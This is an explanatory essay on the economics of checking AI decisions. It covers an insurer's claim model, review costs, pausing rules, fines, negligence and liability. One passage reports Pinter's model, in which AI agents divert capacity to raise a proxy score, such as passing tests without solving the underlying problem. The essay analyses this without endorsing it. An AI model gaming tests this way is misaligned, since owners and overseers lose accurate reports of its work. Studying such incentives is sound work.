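OpenAI's new system is meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company therefore accepts that false alarms will sometimes stop work.

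Whether such a rule makes sense depends on the cost of stopping, *H*, the damage a real fault would do in the same time, *D*, and the chance that the alarm is real, *p*. If stopping prevents all of the damage, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *D* > *H*.

Returning the 80,000 unreviewed claims to human handlers would cost the insurer about $3,300 a day more than leaving them to a model that is working properly. The fault in the sampling example costs about $5,500 a day, so the insurer should stop the model only if it is at least 60% sure that the fault is real. Its monthly sample averages 0.3 false alarms a year, so if real faults occur once in five years, only about 40% of alarms are real. After an alarm, the insurer would do better to leave the model running for another day and pay experts $2,400 to check 60 more claims. But if the suspected fault could cost $50,000 a day, a 7% chance that it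 is real would justify stopping at once.

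## When the loss falls on someone else

So far the insurer has counted only its own losses. A claimant whom the model wrongly refuses may have to borrow money to mend a roof, and that cost never appears in the insurer's accounts. Suppose each wrong decision costs the claimant $1,000 on average, on top of the $500 it costs the insurer. (Both figures are net, so money that merely passes from one to the other cancels out when we add them.) For the two together, the break-even error rate is

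$8 / (0.8 × $1,500) ≈ 0.67%,

a third of the insurer's own 2%. The model gets 0.75% of the 80,000 unreviewed claims wrong, which is now above the break-even rate. Reviewing them would prevent 480 errors.

| Reviewing the other 80,000 claims (illustrative) | Insurer | Claimants | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews | $640,000 | $0 | $640,000 |
| Loss prevented | $240,000 | $480,000 | $720,000 |
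| Net gain | −$400,000 | $480,000 | $80,000 |

The reviews are worth more than they cost, but the insurer would lose $400,000 a year by buying them. Customers can't see how often an insurer's model is wrong. If they could, they might pay extra for a more careful insurer.

The model should still decide the claims when the harm to claimants is counted. With the present reviews, 880 of its wrong decisions take effect each year, compared with 1,500 if human handlers decided, so claimants as a group are also better off with the model. The case for the extra reviews is narrow. They would cost more than they saved if an error cost the claimant less than about $833, and nobody currently records what claimants lose.

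Complaints shift some of this cost back to the insurer, but few people complain. Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the American government's insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and customers appealed about 0.3% of them, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health-policy research organisation. Insurers upheld about two thirds of these denials on appeal, so appeals reversed roughly one denial in a thousand. KFF had also found that only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert.

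People who appeal often win. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans within America's public insurance for older and disabled people, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. This doesn't mean four in five refusals were wrong, because people probably appeal the strongest cases, and some original requests may only have lacked a document. The figures also don't separate decisions by software from those by people. But they suggest an insurer can refuse many valid requests and face appeals on few of them.

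### When firms' agents harm other firms

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies a different kind of outside harm, which falls on other firms. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views in the paper are Pinter's own.

In the model, each firm installs some AI capacity and hires workers from a fixed pool. Its AI agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a "proxy score", for instance by passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner doesn't value the score, but the agent values both the score and the firm's profit. It therefore diverts capacity until

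expected profit from one more unit of useful capacity = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*),

where *b* is the capacity it has diverted, *b*₀ is a constant and ψ is the weight it gives to the score. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the likelier is a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. No single owner can noticeably change that probability, so each ignores its own contribution.

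Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to score well without doing the work. Verification of intensity *s* multiplies ψ by exp(−*s*), and its cost rises with the square of *s*. An owner buys capacity and verification until the last dollar spent on each adds the same profit.

Pinter shows that owners don't necessarily buy too little verification, even though they ignore the common loss. If one firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work and the firm hires more people at the going wage. But if every firm verifies more, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, and the agents go back to diverting some of the capacity, so each owner gets a smaller improvement than expected. If there were no common risk, people would be better off if every firm verified slightly less. But more verification also makes the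 common loss less likely, and either effect may be larger.

The answer is clearer if firms pay for the extra verification by installing less AI. In Pinter's numerical example, firms install about 1.2 units of capacity, of which the agents divert 0.44. Cutting capacity by 0.0054 units pays for an increase of 0.01 in *s*, which reduces diversion by about 0.0055 units. Because diversion falls by slightly more than capacity, useful work rises very slightly. The common loss also becomes less likely, and total spending stays the same. An owner acting alone has already chosen the most profitable mix and would gain nothing from this shift, so firms have to make it together.

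Pinter proves this only for small shifts, and warns that a subsidy for verification would generally have different effects. The common risk may also be small at present. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. These figures rest on guesses by language models, so they are weak evidence of the problem's true size.

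The doubt about extra verification doesn't apply to the insurer's 80,000 claims. The insurer's simple model diverts nothing, and claimants would get most of the benefit of the reviews whatever happened to wages. But Pinter's result gives anyone who requires more checking a reason to ask what firms will give up to pay for it.

### Cheap decisions and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that unchecked work will spread as automation gets cheaper. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate it is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The other cost is

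cost to verify = wage × time until the truth comes out / reviewer's experience.

More experienced reviewers reach a judgment sooner, but if wages rise faster than experience does, their checks become more expensive. Experience may also become scarcer, because people acquire it by doing the routine work that firms automate. An insurer that stops employing claims handlers may have nobody left in ten years who can audit its model, unless it trains assessors another way.

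A firm automates a task when the model costs less than a person, and verifies the result only when verification costs less than the firm is willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". The insurer's 80,000 claims are in this zone because the model decides a claim for $0.50 instead of the $12 a person costs, while a review costs $8 and saves the insurer only $3. If the insurer also bore the claimants' losses, the same review would save it $9, and the claims would no longer be in the zone.

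Leaving them unchecked is rational for the firm because it pays the full cost of verification but bears only a share of the harm. The insurer's share is a third. As a firm's share approaches zero, so does the amount it will spend on verification. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's verification produces tools and knowledge that others can use without paying. If buyers can't tell verified work from unverified, careful suppliers may also lose business to cheaper ones.

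This argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how fast either cost is changing. They predict that the gap will keep widening because they assume that verification depends on human time, which is partly true by definition. Once a check becomes routine, like a software test that code either passes or fails, they count it as execution instead of verification. The checks still counted as verification therefore need human judgement, but how much verification will remain is an open question. Their formula also includes the entire wait until the outcome is known in the cost of verification, whereas an assessor can judge a claim from the file in minutes.

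Catalini and colleagues accept that AI checks will become very cheap, but expect the checker to miss the same errors as the model it checks. The tests by Litvak and by Hu and colleagues showed that this is a real problem, but that a buyer can reduce it by choosing a different kind of checker.

Suppose the insurer ran the $0.10 software checker described earlier on its 80,000 low-risk claims. If the checker flagged 70% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, and people reviewed the alarms, checking and review would cost about $43,000. They would prevent 336 errors, saving the insurer $168,000 and claimants $336,000. The insurer would pay for this without any outside pressure, and would still gain if the checker flagged only a fifth of the errors. Cheaper checking can therefore remove much of the harm to others. But the insurer still has a reason to underspend, because it will stop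 when the next check costs more than the insurer itself would save.

The premise is more convincing for work such as corporate strategy, one of Catalini and colleagues' examples, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right.

### Making the firm pay for the harm

The classic remedy, from the economist Arthur Pigou, is to charge people for the harm they do to others. If the insurer had to pay $1,000 to every claimant it wronged, each error would cost it $1,500, and it would review the 80,000 claims out of self-interest.

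Many errors never come to light, so the charge for those that do has to be higher. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, prove a simple version of this for an employee who checks an AI system's work. Let *x* be the employee's effort, *c*(*x*) its cost, and δ(*x*) the chance that a defect gets through. Each defect does damage *D* to others. An audit detects it with probability *p* and leads to a fine *F*. The employee wants to minimise

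*c*(*x*) + *pF*δ(*x*),

while the best effort for everyone minimises

*c*(*x*) + *D*δ(*x*).

If *pF* = *D*, these are the same function, so the same effort minimises both. Xu and colleagues call this "Pigouvian verification alignment". The fine *F* should equal the damage *D* divided by the chance of detection *p*.

A regulator could apply this rule to the insurer by having independent experts check a random 1,000 of its 80,000 claims each year. Each error would have a one-in-80 chance of detection, so the fine should be $80,000. Without reviews, the insurer would expect 7.5 detected errors and $600,000 in fines, the same amount its 600 errors cost claimants. Reviewing the claims would reduce the expected fines by $480,000 at a net cost of $400,000, so the insurer would save money by reviewing them. The experts' checks would cost $40,000, half of the reviews' $80,000 overall gain. The insurer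 already buys a sample of this size, but the regulator would have to take over choosing the claims and the experts, because each error found would cost the insurer $80,000.

The theorem assumes that the fine can be collected, that the chance of detection is fixed, that the person who pays is indifferent to risk, and that effort affects nothing else of value. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues described penalties to AI models that played employees, and nobody paid anything, so the experiments don't test whether real fines work on people.

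Under a *negligence* rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in 1947. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times its size, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a precaution prevents only part of the harm, its cost should be compared with that part. An $8 review of a low-risk claim prevents, on average, $6 of harm to the claimant and $3 to the insurer. An insurer that skips the review is therefore negligent if the court counts both losses, but not if it counts only the claimant's. Counting both makes more economic sense, because the total determines whether the review is worth its cost.

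If the court does count both, negligence gives the insurer a stronger incentive to review claims than strict liability does. An insurer that reviews the claims owes nothing under negligence, even for the 120 errors its reviewers would miss, whereas strict liability makes it pay for those errors however careful it was. If only some wronged claimants collect their $1,000, the insurer would buy the reviews under negligence if more than 67% of them collected, but under strict liability only if more than 83% did. American patients appeal at rates far below both figures.

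A regulator could instead require the reviews, which would not depend on anyone complaining. But it would have to know each model's error rate, because if another insurer's model got only 0.3% of its low-risk claims wrong, the same $8 review would prevent only $3.60 of harm. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and that liability falls short because firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, also considers administrative costs. Because the weaknesses differ, liability and regulation can each make up for some of the other's.

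### Where the remedies break down

If errors surface only through appeals, at the 0.3% rate on HealthCare.gov, the fine for a $1,000 mistake would have to exceed $300,000. It is hard to imagine a court imposing that. A negligence rule would work no better, because no court will examine the insurer's care unless somebody sues. Required reviews would still take place, but an inspector who only counts them can't tell how many errors they catch. If hurried reviewers caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, the records would look the same, but $640,000 of reviews would prevent only $360,000 of harm.

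Other harms are visible but hard to trace to a cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can be difficult to connect a harm to a specific design choice, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk. The model's developer, the company that built the application, the organisation that uses it and the user may also share responsibility. Someone whose insurance claim was wrongly refused knows which insurer refused it, but to prove negligence may have to show which missing check would have caught the mistake.

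*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes proposals to presume that an AI system was defective unless its developer or user shows otherwise. It also reports that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive recognises that victims have difficulty getting evidence, though the EU never adopted a separate directive on AI liability. Such a presumption helps victims, but it will sometimes make a careful firm pay for harm it didn't cause. Minimum checks require no proof in the individual case, but a regulator that can't trace errors to their causes has little basis for deciding which checks to require.

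Lawmakers could also make the provider of the underlying model liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that this directly raises spending on safety, but also makes the business less profitable for everyone involved, which limits what they can invest in safety. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs.

Liability is weakest when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. In an earlier example, a fault that spoiled 20,000 decisions had a one-in-twenty chance of occurring each year. Such a fault would cost claimants $20,000,000. If the supplier is liable for all of it but has only $5,000,000, its expected payment is $250,000 a year, a quarter of the expected harm.

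Suppose the supplier could halve the chance of the fault by spending $200,000 a year. This would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, but under strict liability it would save the supplier only $125,000, so the supplier would decline. Under a negligence rule, the precaution would save the supplier the full $250,000 if a court would treat it as reasonable care, so the supplier would pay for it. If the precaution cost $300,000 a year, the supplier would decline under either rule.

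Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof*. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the problem as especially serious for AI legal services, because many providers are young companies with little money. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), large firms can be judgment-proof too. That paper discusses compulsory insurance as a remedy, since a premium that reflects the risk makes the firm pay for the expected harm in advance. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm has no reason to insure against a loss it would never have to pay. Research on environmental liability suggests that such mandates can work, but AI suppliers may struggle to comply because underwriters are adding AI exclusions to their policies.

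Minimum checks don't depend on a firm's wealth in the same way. A regulator can stop a firm from operating until it carries out the checks, even if the firm could never pay for the harm.

### When required checks cost too much

Required checks can easily cost more than the harm they prevent. Once the insurer has the software checker, reviewing the roughly 75,600 low-risk claims it doesn't flag would cost about $605,000 and prevent only $216,000 of harm, including harm to claimants. A law requiring a person to review every claim might make sense when it passed but soon waste nearly $390,000 a year.

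Even before the checker arrives, reviewers would erase the $80,000 gain if they wrongly changed more than about one in 1,500 correct decisions.

Excessive penalties can also drive firms away from the safer option. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that relying on liability alone may cause too much caution when a technology is new and uncertain. Suppose a law imposed an expected penalty of more than $2,000, twice the harm to the claimant, for each wrong decision that reached a claimant, but only when software made the decision. Human handlers would then cost the insurer less than the model, even if it had every one of the model's decisions reviewed. If the insurer went back to human handlers, wrong decisions reaching claimants would rise from 400 to 1,500.

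Rules may also reward insurers for requiring more paperwork. Since 2026, American health insurers in several public programmes have had to publish how often they refuse to approve treatment in advance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found the figures informative but hard for the public to find and compare. Insurers must publish percentages but not the number of requests, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% of refusals on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. KFF also notes that an insurer may have a high approval rate because it requires approval for many services that it almost always allows. An insurer could therefore improve its published record by making more patients ask permission.

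Fixed requirements burden small firms most, because a small insurer needs about as many test cases as a large one. For our insurer, a $60,000 validation test comes to $0.60 a claim. An insurer with 5,000 claims a year would pay $12 a claim, as much as a human handler costs, and the test would cost more than the $45,000 the insurer could save by delegating. If the rule accepted a 400-case test for $16,000, the insurer would keep most of that saving.

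Many rules exempt small firms. American guidance on bank models mainly targets large banks, and Illinois's audit law covers only large developers. But a claimant loses the same $1,000 whether the insurer is large or small, and a small firm is less likely to be able to pay for the harm it causes. Exempting small firms therefore removes required checks where liability is also likely to be weakest.
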